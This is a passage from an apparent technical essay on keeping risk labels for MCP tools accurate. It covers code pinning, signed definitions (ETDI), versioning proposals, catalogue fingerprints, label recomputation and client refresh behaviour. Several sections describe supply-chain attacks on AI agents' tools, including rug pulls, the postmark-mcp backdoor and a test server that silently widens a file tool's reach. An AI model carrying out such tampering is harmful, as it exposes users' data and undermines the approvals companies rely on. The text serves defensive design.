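A client can't pin the code on a remote server that someone else runs, because the operator can deploy new code at any time. Even if the operator publishes the source or reports a version number with each response, the client has no ordinary way to check that the server is running that code.

Code pinning is unavailable for about half of the servers in the official MCP registry because they are offered only as remote services. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, counted every entry in the registry on 22 August 2026. Of 24,135 servers, 49.7% were available only as remote services, 43.6% only as packages to install, and about 5% as both. Five weeks earlier, 42.6% were remote-only and 50.4% were package-only. These figures rely on what publishers declare and count a server with no users the same as a popular one,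 so they don't show what share of tool calls goes to remote servers.

Even the address gives limited assurance. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) found registry entries whose publishers had moved the service to a different host under the same name, with no mechanism for notifying existing clients. A client can at least store the address and block connections to a new one.

Some tools launched with a local command still run on a remote server. The package mcp-remote, for example, runs on the user's machine and relays calls to a server elsewhere. Pinning mcp-remote fixes the version of the relay, but the tool's code on the server can change. Anyone who labels tools therefore has to check where a tool's code runs before treating a version number as evidence that the label still holds.

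If the publisher also offers an installable package, the company can switch to that and pin it. If the publisher releases the source, the company can run its own copy. Otherwise the company can pin only the definition, and a label inferred from the server's code may no longer hold once the publisher changes that code.

### Dated API versions

A pinned local server often also depends on remote code, which is how the 30-day erasure rule could change what archive_ticket does. Some companies let callers keep part of a service's behaviour fixed by choosing a dated API version.

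The payments company Stripe and the code-hosting service GitHub both work this way. A program names the version it expects in a header sent with each request, called Stripe-Version at Stripe and X-GitHub-Api-Version at GitHub. When either company makes a change that would break existing programs, such as renaming a field or making an optional parameter compulsory, it puts the change into a version with a later date. Programs that ask for the earlier version can continue as before.

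Stripe's current code handles every request, including those for an old version, rather than running an old copy of the service. Stripe's engineers have described how the service produces a response in its current format and then converts it back, one version at a time, until it has the format the program requested. A dated version mainly keeps the interface the same: which requests the service accepts, what the fields are called and what form the answer takes. It may also preserve some older behaviour if the company considers a change to that behaviour breaking.

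Suppose the helpdesk service offered dated versions of its API and the server's code requested the one from 1 March 2026. If the service later renamed its archive operation, the server's requests would still work. But the 30-day erasure rule would probably still apply, because it concerns stored tickets, not request formats. The wider credential would also take effect, because permissions belong to the account. Pinning the server's code doesn't prevent these two changes either.

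Pinning the server's code pins the Stripe API version only if the code sends the version number with every request. If the code leaves it out, Stripe uses the account's default version, which an administrator can raise in the account's settings without changing the server.

GitHub also releases additions that it considers compatible in its older API versions. A server with fixed code usually won't use a new optional parameter, so its tools gain no new powers. The exception is a general-purpose tool that lets the model write the whole request. If the service adds a deletion operation, such a tool can call it immediately, even though the tool's code, definition and API version haven't changed since somebody approved it.

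Dated versions eventually expire. GitHub has committed to supporting each one for at least 24 months after it releases the next one. When support ends, the publisher has to adapt the server to a newer version, and the company has to replace the code it pinned.

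## Relying on publishers to version and sign their changes

When a company replaces the code it pinned, someone has to work out what the new release does differently. The publisher usually knows, so people who hold the second view want publishers to sign each tool definition, give it a version number, and issue a new version whenever the tool changes. A client could then compare two versions instead of guessing what a hash mismatch means.

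### What the publisher can tell a client

A hash mismatch looks the same whether the publisher corrected a spelling mistake or added permanent deletion. The client can display the altered text, but unless the publisher says whether the tool's effects have changed, the reviewer has to judge that from the wording.

The publisher can also report changes that don't appear in the tool's definition. It wrote the code that makes archive_ticket email customers, so it can announce the emails in advance. Clients that connect to a remote server can't inspect its code, so the announcement may be the only notice they get.

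Relying on publishers also saves work, because a publisher can analyse a change once for thousands of clients. Only the operator of a remote server can keep an old version running beside the new one. GitLab planned to do this for its own tools in *Establish a versioning system for MCP tools*, with support for the current and previous versions.

The publisher's knowledge helps with approval only if the publisher sorts changes by their consequences. MCProspero's *RFC 001* (2026) describes a working system that sorts them differently. When a client calls a tool using an old definition, the server includes a notice for the model in the tool's response. If only the instructions have changed, the model adopts the new ones without telling the user. If the server has new tools or parameters but old calls still work, the model suggests reconnecting at a convenient moment. If old calls no longer work,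 the model stops and asks the user to reconnect.

MCProspero built this to keep clients up to date, and the three grades suit that purpose. But the purge option would count as a new capability, which is the middle grade, even though it changes the worst effect of archive_ticket from reversible to irreversible.

### How ETDI works

The Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI), which Bhatt and colleagues proposed in 2025, is the most detailed plan for signed tool definitions. The publisher digitally signs a definition with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed that exact text.

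A signed definition for archive_ticket might look like this, with invented field names, shortened values and no schemas:

```json
{
  "name": "archive_ticket",
  "version": "1.2.3",
  "description": "Archive a support ticket. Staff can restore it later.",
  "permissions": ["tickets:archive"],
  "apiContract": "sha256:77f0...",
  "signature": "MEUCIQ..."
}
```

The scheme works as follows.

1. The publisher creates the two keys and makes the public one available, for instance through a trusted registry of keys or inside the user's application.
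2. It writes the definition, including a version number and the permissions the tool needs, and signs all of it.
3. The client fetches the definition and checks the signature. If the signature is missing or invalid, the client can hide the tool, warn the user or block calls.
4. When the client meets a tool for the first time, it shows the definition and permissions to the user and asks for approval.
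5. After approval, the client stores the version, the permissions and a hash of the definition.
6. Whenever it checks the definition again, it compares the new copy with what it stored.

Bhatt and colleagues give pseudocode for the last step. The outcome depends on the version and the hash:

| What the client receives, with a valid signature | What the client does |
|---|---|
| Same version, same content | Continues without asking |
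| Same version, different content | Logs tampering and asks the user to approve the tool again |
| Higher version | Asks the user to approve the new version |
| Lower version | Logs a warning, then allows it, warns the user or blocks it, as the client's policy decides |

The second row matters when the publisher cheats. The project's documentation, *Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI)*, describes a weather tool whose server alters version 1.0 without changing the version number. The signature check catches this only if whoever made the alteration didn't have the private key. A publisher can sign the altered text again, and then only the stored hash exposes the change, as it would without signatures.

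The last row leaves a gap because an old definition's signature stays valid. A server could go back to a version with a known flaw, and a lenient client would accept it.

ETDI also lets a publisher include a hash of an API contract, a machine-readable list of the requests a web service accepts and the responses it returns. If the contract changes, so does the hash, and the publisher has to issue a new version, which makes clients ask for approval again. This could reveal a change behind a tool whose description and schema stayed the same. But the publisher has to notice the new contract and recompute the hash, and the contract may well omit a rule such as erasure after 30 days.

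In a second form of the scheme, publishers rely on OAuth, a widely used standard for granting programs limited access to accounts. An identity provider, a service that vouches for people's identities, issues a signed token tied to one tool, one version and a list of permissions. The provider can revoke the token if it learns that the publisher has been compromised, which it can't do with a hash stored on the user's machine.

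### The evidence for ETDI

Bhatt and colleagues support the design with demonstration code and a written security analysis. The analysis explains which parts of ETDI should stop impersonation and rug pulls. Their work is evidence that developers can build such a system, but they don't report how many harmful changes the code caught in a test, how much delay it added or how users responded to the prompts. They expect delays from checking tokens and consulting policies, and they warn that users may struggle with complicated approval requests.

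In ETDI's own "Daily Wallpaper" example, new code on the server uploads the user's documents. ETDI requires a new version for any change in functionality, but the client can check only the definition. If the wallpaper tool's publisher changes the code and leaves the definition alone, the signature is still valid, the hash still matches and no prompt appears.

Bhatt and colleagues also propose having a separate program check each action against a policy, which could stop the upload. They acknowledge that this works only if the server and client send all data access through that program. A dishonest publisher has no reason to do so, so the user's side would have to enforce it.

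Later proposals also use signatures. *MCPS* (Sharif, 2026) specifies a layer around the existing protocol that signs individual messages as well as tool definitions. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may submit to the body that sets internet standards, and it expires in February 2027.

### Two proposals to change the protocol

ETDI adds a layer to the Model Context Protocol, but publishers and clients would be more likely to adopt versions and digests if the protocol itself defined them. The specification currently uses a tool's name as its unique identifier. Two Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs), which are formal proposals to change the protocol, would add more identifying information.

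SEP-1575 would give each tool a semantic version. A client that had approved version 1.2.3 of archive_ticket could then detect that the server now offers 1.3.0. *MCP Server Versioning and Backwards Compatibility* (2026) describes a related request for guidance, which sets out rules for using such numbers. Under these rules, publishers should keep a tool's name the same across minor versions and raise the first number when they break its schema. They must not change a tool's behaviour while its name and version stay the same.

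Semantic version numbers, however, indicate whether a change is compatible with existing calls, not whether it alters the harm a tool can do. Adding an optional purge parameter is a compatible change, so a publisher following the convention would move from 1.2.3 to 1.3.0. Renaming ticket_id to id would break existing calls and require 2.0.0, although the tool would do exactly what it did before. A client that asked for approval only when the first number rose would therefore ask about the new name but not about the purge option. To be safe, the client has to treat every new version as a possible change of consequence, as ETDI does.

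**SEP-1766** would require servers to publish a SHA-256 digest for every tool, according to MCP Hangar's *ADR-004* (2026). A client can already compute its own digest, but a published one would give organisations a common reference. An administrator could approve a digest once for a whole company, and a security researcher could warn others about a specific one. Everyone would need to compute the digest from the same canonical form of the tool definition. The client would also have to recompute the digest from the definition it received, because a dishonest server could send the old digest with a new definition.

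MCP Hangar, which makes a gateway between agents and their tools, decided to support SEP-1766 before it was accepted. Hangar's design requires an administrator to approve each new digest. The team rejected automatic approval of the first digest a gateway receives, calling it a security risk. Each organisation can choose whether a mismatch is only logged, triggers a warning or blocks the tool, and can set a separate rule for servers that publish no digest.

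Neither proposal has become part of the protocol. MCProspero called both active in March 2026, and MCP Hangar recorded SEP-1766 as open and unmerged on 1 May. The Model Context Protocol project's official list of proposals, which includes one dated 5 October 2026, contains neither. Every entry on it is marked accepted or final, so the two missing proposals may still be under discussion or may have lapsed. The project has finalised a proposal on how long clients may cache a tool list, which limits how old a definition can get but doesn't identify its version.

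### What the registry records

The official MCP registry, still in preview, already makes publishers version their servers. An entry for the helpdesk server might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "com.example/helpdesk",
  "description": "Manage support tickets",
  "version": "1.2.3",
  "packages": [
    {
      "registryType": "npm",
      "identifier": "helpdesk-mcp",
      "version": "1.2.3",
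      "transport": { "type": "stdio" }
    }
  ]
}
```

The Model Context Protocol registry requires every entry to have a version, and publishers can't reuse a version or edit its entry after publication. The registry rejects version ranges such as ^1.2.3. Publishers also can't currently delete a server, according to Model Context Protocol's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

The registry recommends semantic versions but accepts any string. A publisher could follow 1.2.3 with a release called "spring", which the registry would mark as the latest. A client couldn't tell from that name whether the release was a small correction or a new design. A semantic version can also be wrong. *MCP Server Versioning and Backwards Compatibility* cites a server called server-everything that reported version 1.0.0 while its package was at 0.6.2.

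A registry entry identifies the server and gives the package to install or the address to connect to, but it doesn't include the server's tool definitions. It wouldn't show that archive_ticket exists, let alone that staff can restore what it archives. For a remote server, the fixed entry may amount to a version number and a web address. The operator can replace every tool at that address without publishing a new entry, and the existing entry will still be accurate, except possibly for the version number.

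Publishers may attach up to 4,096 bytes of their own data to an entry. Stacklok, the company behind the ToolHive registry, uses this space partly to list a server's tools. The space would hold about a dozen definitions as short as archive_ticket's, or digests for several dozen tools, but publishers don't have to include either.

Server Cards, which the project has also finalised, don't fill the gap. A card is a small file that a server publishes at a standard address so that clients can learn about the server before connecting. According to *MCP Server Cards* (Tiwari, 2026), it covers the server's identity, addresses and supported protocol versions, but deliberately leaves out the tools, which clients discover when they connect.

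The registry ties a version to particular code for one type of package, a ready-made server bundle called an MCPB file. The publisher must include the file's SHA-256 hash in the registry entry. The registry doesn't check the hash, but a client can compare it with the hash of the file it downloads.

### A fingerprint for a whole catalogue

Some publishers provide more than the protocol or the registry requires. EDITED, a retail data company, runs a remote MCP server that reports a fingerprint of its whole catalogue when a client connects. According to EDITED's *Versioning & breaking changes*, the fingerprint is a hash of every tool's name, input schema and output schema, plus similar details of the other items the server offers. Customers can store the fingerprint and have an automatic test fail when it changes.

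EDITED leaves descriptions and titles out so that customers don't get used to ignoring alarms about wording. Annotations aren't among the inputs it lists either. If the helpdesk server used the same method, its fingerprint would respond to events as follows:

| Event | Does the fingerprint change? |
|---|---|
| archive_ticket gains a purge parameter | Yes |
| The description no longer promises that staff can restore tickets | No |
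| The server's code starts emailing customers | No |
| A tool that this customer isn't allowed to use gains a parameter | Yes |
| Part of the service fails and its tools disappear from the list | No |
| The gateway restarts while part of the service is unreachable | Yes |

A changed fingerprint is therefore a good reason to fetch the tool list and compare it with the last one, as EDITED recommends. If the fingerprint hasn't changed, the names and schemas are probably the same, but other parts of the definition may have changed. A client's own hash of the full definition is a stronger basis for keeping a consequence label, because it would also detect the missing promise about restoring tickets.

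Customers also have to trust EDITED's calculation. The fingerprint covers tools that some customers can't see, so those customers can't recompute it. The server also reports its gateway's build, but EDITED states that customers can't tie a hosted service to a specific build. The gateway passes on responses from other systems, whose code can change separately.

EDITED promises 30 days' notice of breaking changes, but it doesn't count new optional parameters or improved descriptions as breaking, so it releases them without notice. If it added an optional purge parameter, the fingerprint would change that day, but customers who didn't check the fingerprint would get no notice.

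Sending the fingerprint is also about to become harder, because the July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol removed the opening handshake. EDITED sends the fingerprint in its reply to that handshake. Its server still uses older revisions, but it would have to attach the fingerprint to another response if it upgraded.

### What a signature proves

A valid signature on a definition shows that someone with the private key signed that text and that nobody has altered it since. It shows who published the definition only if the client obtained the right public key and the publisher kept the private one secret. It doesn't show that the description is true, because a publisher can sign a false description, deliberately or by mistake. MCProspero cites a study of 10,240 MCP servers in which about 13% had significant mismatches between description and code, which valid signatures would not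 reveal.

The signature also doesn't cover the code, as the postmark-mcp backdoor illustrates. A client that knew Postmark's public key could have seen that Postmark hadn't signed the copied package, so signatures do protect against impersonation. But if a user had knowingly accepted the other developer's key, the hidden blind copy added in version 1.0.16 very probably left the definitions unchanged, so the old signatures would still have matched.

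A publisher could sign a digest of the server's code together with the definition. The client could check the installed files against that digest if the server runs on the user's own machine, but with a remote server it would again have to trust the operator about which code was running.

Supporters of signing can answer that it makes publishers accountable. A publisher that signs "Staff can restore it later" can't plausibly deny having promised it. *MCP SEP*, a proposal for a public feed of server changes, argues that when an agent's purchase or contract is disputed, the agent's operator needs to reconstruct what the server claimed at the time. The operator can't do that if the publisher has overwritten the only copy. A signed history also lets an analyst compare any two versions and reassess only the tools that changed.

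These are advantages over a bare hash if someone keeps the signed copies. Accountability should influence a company with customers and a reputation more than a developer who can delete an account and start again. It also comes after the harm, so a signed promise might help a company claim compensation for erased tickets but wouldn't restore them.

### An honest publisher who doesn't know

Suppose the publisher of archive_ticket does everything supporters of this view ask. It signs the definition as version 1.2.3, publishes a digest, registers the server under the same number and describes every change it makes. The library's maintainers then make permanent deletion the default in release 2.4.2, which the server's version range allows.

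A company installs helpdesk-mcp 1.2.3 on a new computer, and npm selects the new library. The registry entry hasn't changed, so the client fetches the definition and finds the approved version, a valid signature and a matching hash. It treats archive_ticket as a reversible write and lets it run without approval, but each call permanently deletes a ticket. The publisher has released nothing and doesn't know that it has broken the rule against changing a tool's behaviour under the same version.

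The result can be worse if the publisher does release a new version. Suppose it fixes how dates are displayed, rebuilds its hosted server with the new library and signs version 1.2.4. ETDI then prompts every user to approve the new version. The release note mentions only the dates, so a careful reviewer who trusts the publisher approves it, and because of the prompt, people have reason to believe somebody checked the tool.

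The publisher finds out when a customer tries to restore a ticket. It can then turn off permanent deletion in its own code and sign version 1.2.5, but this protects only tickets archived afterward. It could have found the problem earlier by archiving and restoring a test ticket before each release. For local installations, it could also have shipped a lock file that npm follows.

The permissions that publishers declare under ETDI could have prevented the loss, even though nobody knew about the new default. The definition lists only permission to archive, so an administrator could issue a credential without permission to delete, if the helpdesk service offers the two separately. The service would then reject the library's request, whether or not anyone had signed the definition.

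## Recomputing the label when its inputs change

The publisher of archive_ticket learned about the library's new default from a customer, after the tickets were gone. The analyst who assigned the label had read release 2.4.1 of the library, but the publisher's new computer had release 2.4.2. A program that compared the installed files with a stored list would have detected the difference before the first call.

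On the third view, a label is the result of an analysis, so whoever stores the label should also record the analysis's inputs and rerun it when any of them changes.

### Why recompute

After a hash mismatch, a person has to work out whether the change matters, and many changes don't affect what a tool can do. *SchemaCaps* (2026), a study of updates that widen a tool's authority, found that pinning whole definitions would have required 2,004 re-approvals of existing tools, 807 of them only because a description or title had changed. Not all 807 were needless, because a new description can carry hidden instructions, but rewording a description doesn't alter the tool's code. Software can instead recompute the label and ask a person to review the change only if the label becomes more severe.

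Recomputing also doesn't depend on what the publisher knows or admits, and it can cover a company's own credentials, which no publisher controls. It can also correct errors that freezing would preserve, by lowering a label that is too severe, for instance after a publisher removes a delete function, or by replacing a mistaken label once somebody improves the analysis.

The practice comes from build systems and incremental program analysis. A build system turns source code into a finished program. It tracks which files each part depends on and, after an edit, rebuilds only the parts that depend on the edited file. Incremental program analysis does the same for conclusions about code, such as whether a function can divide by zero. Nobody seems to have worked out the full rule for recomputing consequence labels, but several projects apply parts of it.

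Among systems in daily use, ChatGPT's plugin directory comes closest to recomputing labels when their inputs change. According to the November 2026 version of OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin*, OpenAI scans each published plugin's MCP server every day, and publishers can request a scan at any time. Software checks each changed tool separately. If a change passes, it goes live without a new submission. If it fails, ChatGPT keeps using the approved definition while the publisher fixes the problem or appeals. New tools stay unavailable until they pass. In August 2026, publishers still had to submit such changes for review. jbrodriguez learned this in *How to surface mcp server updates for an existing plugin* after editing one tool's description.

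The scan covers schemas, descriptions, annotations and server instructions. At submission, OpenAI also requires publishers to explain why each annotation fits the tool's behaviour. A written claim that a tool is "functionally read-only" doesn't override a readOnlyHint of false. *Clarification needed on rejection feedback* describes a submission that reviewers rejected because the annotations didn't appear to match what the tools did. But the scan reads what a server sends, and OpenAI doesn't host the code. If archive_ticket began emailing customers, its definition would stay the same and the scan would have nothing new to assess.

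### What to store with the label

A record for archive_ticket might look like this, with invented values:

```json
{
  "tool": "archive_ticket",
  "label": "reversible write",
  "inputs": {
    "definition": "sha256:41c0...",
    "code": "sha256:9b7e...",
    "lockFile": "sha256:d2f8...",
    "apiVersion": "2026-03-01",
    "apiSpecification": "sha256:08be...",
    "retentionPage": "sha256:60aa...",
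    "credential": ["archive", "restore", "delete", "queue:support"]
  },
  "findings": [
    { "claim": "No call can delete permanently",
      "from": ["definition", "code", "lockFile"] },
    { "claim": "Staff can restore archived tickets indefinitely",
      "from": ["apiSpecification", "retentionPage", "credential"] }
  ],
  "analyser": "label-tool 0.9.2",
  "computed": "2026-09-14"
}
```

The first three hashes work as they do under freezing, except that a mismatch starts an analysis. The API version and specification cover the part of the remote service that its operator publishes in machine-readable form. The company should keep a full copy of the documentation page as well as its hash, because a reviewer will need to see which sentence changed.

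The findings link each conclusion to the inputs that support it. If the helpdesk service edits its retention page, only the claim about restoring tickets needs rechecking. If the publisher changes the server's code, the analyser rechecks the claim about deletion.

*MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026), a set of tests for MCP server developers, includes a similar record. It stores conclusions beside raw data because a schema can show that a parameter accepts any text, but not that the text is a destination for sensitive data. The record marks high-risk parameters and notes whether each tool brings data in or passes it on.

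The record includes the analyser's version because the label depends on the analyser, even though the tool doesn't. A bug fix in the analyser is a reason to recompute every label the old version produced. If a language model performs the analysis, the record should include the model's name and its instructions. Even then, a second run on identical inputs may give a different label.

A changed input can trigger re-analysis only if the record lists it. If the analyst had never opened the helpdesk library, the record might contain only the server's own package, and the switch to permanent deletion would go unnoticed. In build systems, a forgotten dependency likewise leaves an out-of-date program that appears current. The remedy is to have the analyser log every file and page it opens instead of relying on somebody to list them.

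*AgentRiskBOM* (2026) proposes a versioned record for a whole agent, covering its tools, credentials, memory, logging and approval requirements. Before each deployment, a program compares versions of the record and flags risky changes, including new destructive tools and wider credential scopes. Investigators can use the record after an incident to establish what the agent had authority to do. The comparison would flag the wider credential in the archive_ticket example if the change went through the company's deployment process, but would miss it if an administrator changed the permissions directly in the helpdesk service.

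### Re-analysis triggers

Some changes produce an event that software can react to, while others take effect without any signal reaching the company.

| Input | Event that should trigger re-analysis | Changes that no event announces |
|---|---|---|
| Tool definition | The server sends a change notice, or a fetched definition has a new hash | None, provided the client fetches the list |
| Server code | The installed files no longer match the stored hash | New code on a server that someone else runs |
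| Dependencies | The lock file or an installed library changes | New libraries on a server that someone else runs |
| Remote service | The operator publishes a new API version, specification or changelog entry | Rules outside those documents, such as erasure after 30 days |
| Configuration and credentials | A settings file changes, or an administrator issues a new credential | Wider access for an existing credential, or a new erasure rule for one queue |

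The company can detect the changes in the last column only through scheduled checks and observed behaviour. A scheduled check can fetch the service's retention page and permission settings and compare them with the stored copies. That finds the 30-day rule if the operator has documented it.

Observed behaviour can reveal changes that nobody has documented. The company could create test tickets and run these checks every month:

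- Archive a ticket whose customer address belongs to the company, and see whether an email arrives.
- Restore a ticket that the tool has just archived.
- Restore another ticket from an earlier month, which would fail under the 30-day rule.
- Use the tool's credential to request a test ticket in another queue, which the service should refuse.

Together, these would catch four of the five changes to archive_ticket. They would miss the purge option because the tests never use it, though it appears in the definition. Tests can also give misleading results if the test account's settings differ from the real account's. Testing an irreversible tool means taking an irreversible action, which may be harmless for a test ticket but not for a payment.

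Somebody also has to interpret the results. In the eleven-week experiment by Chen and colleagues, one tool that reports current conditions gave a different answer every time, which is expected for live data.

On day 69, another tool began to return a different list of the folders it could access. The researchers reasonably excluded this from their count, because they were studying whether servers had changed and the cause was a change on their own machine. But it would have been a useful warning that a consequence label might be out of date, because the folders a tool can reach are part of its configuration and help determine the harm it can do.

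### Early cutoff

Build systems use a rule called early cutoff to avoid recomputing everything after every edit. If a programmer edits a comment, the build system recompiles that file. If the output is identical to the previous output, the system doesn't rebuild anything that depends on it.

An analyser can work in stages and apply the same rule:

1. It compares the hashes of all inputs with the stored ones.
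2. It reads the changed code and lists the operations the tool can perform, such as "archive one ticket".
3. It uses the documentation and the credential to find the worst effect of those operations.
4. It assigns the label.
5. The client applies the company's approval rules to the label.

Suppose a new release of the helpdesk server only fixes how it displays dates. The code has a new hash, so the analyser runs the second stage, but the list of operations is unchanged and the analyser stops there. With library release 2.4.2, the list changes from "archive one ticket" to "permanently delete one ticket", so the analyser continues and the label becomes "irreversible write". Stopping early saves the most work when the third stage needs a language model or a person to read documentation.

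A stage should stop the process only if its result contains everything later stages need. If the second stage recorded only that the server calls the library's remove function, its result would be the same under both library releases, so the analyser would stop too soon and keep a label that was no longer valid.

*SchemaCaps* found a real case of this problem. Its simplest rule requires approval only if the new schema accepts a call that the old one would have rejected. The rule produced 693 prompts, compared with 1,197 for pinning input schemas, but it silently accepted 22 changes that the full method would have flagged. The full method classified seven of these as widening the tool's authority and left the other 15 undecided. The simple rule missed them because it doesn't check which values take effect.

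The full method can also miss changes in behaviour. It ignores descriptions, so a publisher can change what a tool does, edit only the description, and avoid a prompt that full pinning would have triggered. *SchemaCaps* acknowledges this as a trade-off for prompting less often. A company that recomputes labels can reduce these misses by inspecting the code, where it has access, after any edit to the definition.

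### Change notices and cache fields

The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol uses notices and expiry times to let clients know that a tool list may have changed.

A client has to ask for notices. As Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions* (2026) explains, it sends a subscriptions/listen request, which opens a long-lived stream from the server. The main part of the request looks like this:

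```json
{
  "method": "subscriptions/listen",
  "params": { "notifications": { "toolsListChanged": true } }
}
```

The server replies with the types of notice it will send, leaving out any it doesn't support. A client that doesn't read this reply may wait for notices the server won't send.

Notices can fail to arrive even when the server supports them. In the Model Context Protocol project's Python library, a server sends a notice when its own code calls the notify_tools_changed function, so a developer can forget the call and an attacker can leave it out. The stream may also break. The July revision removed the feature that let a server resend messages after a broken stream, so a client should fetch the list again whenever it reconnects. For a local server, it must also request notices again.

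Expiry times work without a stream. Every complete response to a tools/list request must now include two extra fields:

```json
{
  "resultType": "complete",
  "tools": [],
  "ttlMs": 300000,
  "cacheScope": "private"
}
```

The ttlMs field gives the time, in milliseconds, that the client may treat the list as fresh, which is five minutes here. Under Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026), a client that needs the list after that period should fetch it again. A notice ends the period at once. The value is only an estimate, and the server may change its tools before the period ends. If a new fetch fails, the client may keep using the old list.

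Caitie McCaffrey proposed the fields in April 2026 so that clients could work without streams, which are hard for many clients to support. She acknowledges that a malicious server could set a very long period, but rates the risk as minimal because clients may ignore the value. A client that relies on a stored label to run tools without approval should set its own maximum. The Python library caps the period at 24 hours, according to Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints*, and a server built with it sends zero by default, which means the list is never fresh.

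The cacheScope field controls how a tool list may be shared. A client may reuse a "private" list only under the same credentials, while a gateway may share a "public" list with anyone. Since a server can offer different tools to different callers, the label's record should identify the credential the client used to fetch the definition. If a server wrongly marks a caller-specific list as public, a gateway could compare one user's stored hashes with another user's tools.

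The revision also recommends a stable tool order and stops tool lists from varying by connection, so a company can fetch and hash the list once for many sessions that use the same credentials. None of these provisions covers the server's code, its libraries or the remote service.

### Old definitions and new code

A cached definition can describe code that the server no longer runs. Suppose the client fetches the helpdesk server's tool list at noon, with an expiry time of five minutes. At 12:01 the publisher installs a release that emails the customer whenever a ticket is archived, and adds a sentence about this to the tool's description. At 12:02 the agent archives a ticket. The client still has the noon definition, and its hash matches the one in the label's record, but the call runs the new code and the customer gets an email.

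Fetching the list immediately before each call shortens the gap but doesn't close it, because the fetch and the call are separate requests. According to the Model Context Protocol announcement of the July release, that release lets any copy of a server handle any request. While a publisher is replacing old copies one by one, an old copy could return the list and a new copy could then run the call.

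The gap can last for weeks if a platform deliberately freezes definitions. An answer in *Clarification on MCP Server URL and Versioning During ChatGPT App Update Submission*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, explains that ChatGPT stored a plugin's tool list at submission but sent every call to the live server. One publisher in the thread waited about two weeks for approval. If that publisher had already updated the server, users ran the new code under the old definitions throughout the wait.

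Company workspaces in ChatGPT treat servers that they connect themselves in a similar way. OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT* describes a "frozen" snapshot of the tools, which stays in use until an administrator reviews an update. The administrator sees the differences, and new tools start disabled. But administrators get no notice that an update is waiting, and existing calls may keep working if the change is compatible with them. The freeze would keep the purge option away from the model, but it would not stop the emails.

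### Clients that refresh late

After a server changes its tool list, the delay before the change appears depends on the client. Zapier, whose MCP server connects agents to many other services, tells customers how to make a new tool appear in each client. The table combines Zapier's advice with advice from the clients' makers.

| Client | When a changed list arrives | As of |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | After a change notice, if the notice arrives | September 2026 |
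| Claude Desktop | On restart, or by itself within a few hours | November 2026 |
| VS Code | When the user reloads the window or restarts | November 2026 |
| Cursor 3.12.17, remote servers | Reliably only after a full restart | November 2026 |
| Slack | After up to 24 hours, unless the user clears the cache | November 2026 |
| ChatGPT, a company's own servers | When an administrator refreshes the list | November 2026 |
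| ChatGPT, published plugins | After a daily scan, if the change passes | November 2026 |

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, responds to notices, but the stream that carries them can be down for hours. According to Anthropic's *Connect Claude Code to tools via MCP*, servers on the new protocol send notices over a stream that some hosts regularly close. After reopening the stream five times in an hour, Claude Code waits about six hours before trying again. If the stream closes within ten seconds, Claude Code makes three attempts and then gives up for that connection. Meanwhile, the user keeps the last tool list unless they reconnect the server by hand.

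Cursor had more serious trouble updating its tool lists in 2026. In July, Mike1111 reported in the Cursor forum thread *MCP Server doesn't update* that version 3.9.16 still displayed a local server's old tools after he pressed the reload button. A Cursor representative confirmed the problem and suggested that the server send a change notice. Staff then confirmed in another thread, *MCP server regression*, that version 3.12.17 ignored those notices. A user of version 3.17.8 found that Cursor still listed tools the server had removed because Cursor never deleted their files. By November, Cursor had given no date for a fix.

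Refreshing tool definitions promptly doesn't help if the client accepts the new ones without checking them. *SchemaCaps* used a test server that changed its read_file tool mid-session. The server removed the tool's sandbox restriction, added a parameter for an external URL, kept the name and description, and sent a proper change notice. The study examined eight clients and libraries, some by running them against this server and others by reading their code or documentation. None of the six whose behaviour could be determined asked for approval again, and the documentation of the other two described no such check. Version 1.31.0 of the protocol's TypeScript library passed the new tool list only to programs that had requested it, didn't compare it with the old one, and sent a call that used the wider definition.

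A company that wants to recompute labels can't rely on clients like these to trigger the process. It has to fetch and compare the definitions itself, for instance in a gateway between the clients and the servers.

### How much of the time a label is stale

A simple approximation shows how delays and scheduled checks combine:

share of time stale ≈ λ[qd + (1 − q)T/2]

- λ (lambda) is the average number of changes per tool per year that make its label stale. Changes that leave the label correct don't count.
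- q is the share of those changes that some event announces.
- d is the average time between an announced change and the new label, including any delay in the client.
- T is the time between scheduled checks.

After an announced change, the label stays wrong for d. An unannounced change falls at a random point between two checks, so the label stays wrong for T/2 on average. The bracket is therefore the average time a label stays wrong after one change, and multiplying it by λ gives the share of a year that the label is wrong. d and T have to be in years, so a value in days has to be divided by 365.

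No measured values exist for a typical company, so this example uses invented ones: λ = 0.2, q = 0.7, d = 1 day and T = 90 days. The bracketed term is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 45 = 14.2 days. Multiplying by 0.2 and dividing by 365 gives about 0.8%, so a company with 500 tools would have about four stale labels at any moment. The next table changes one value at a time.

| Values | Average days stale per change | Share of time stale | Stale labels among 500 |
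|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 14.2 | 0.78% | 3.9 |
| Immediate response to announced changes (d = 0) | 13.5 | 0.74% | 3.7 |
| Events announce 90% of changes (q = 0.9) | 5.4 | 0.30% | 1.5 |
| Monthly checks (T = 30 days) | 5.2 | 0.28% | 1.4 |
| Daily checks (T = 1 day) | 0.85 | 0.05% | 0.2 |

With these values, almost all the stale time comes from changes that no event announces. Reacting faster to notices therefore barely helps, while monthly checks cut the total by almost two thirds. The company can also remove the risk from announced changes by requiring approval for every call to a tool while its re-analysis is pending. It can analyse new versions of pinned code before installing them, so the old label never applies to the new code.

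The approximation assumes that changes are rare enough not to overlap and that they happen independently of the checks. A dishonest publisher might make a change just after a check, which would leave the label wrong for the full 90 days instead of 45. Checking at random times makes this harder to plan. The result also measures the share of time that a label is wrong, not the share of calls or damage involved. A stale label matters more on a tool that agents use all day than on one they rarely use.

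The formula also depends on re-analysis always producing the right label, which is doubtful and needs its own evidence, and on scheduled checks detecting every change. With λ = 0.2, the 500 tools undergo 100 label-changing updates a year. If the checks can't detect five of them, because a remote operator changed private code or an undocumented rule, those five labels stay wrong however often the company runs the checks. By the end of the first year, they would outnumber the four stale labels in the original estimate.

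## Judging each call instead of trusting a stored label

Some changes to a tool don't show up in anything a company can check, however often it reruns its analysis. People who hold the fourth view conclude that nobody can keep a stored label current for a service the client doesn't control. They would instead base the decision on the call the agent is about to make, and on limits that hold however the tool has changed.

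### The case for deciding at the call

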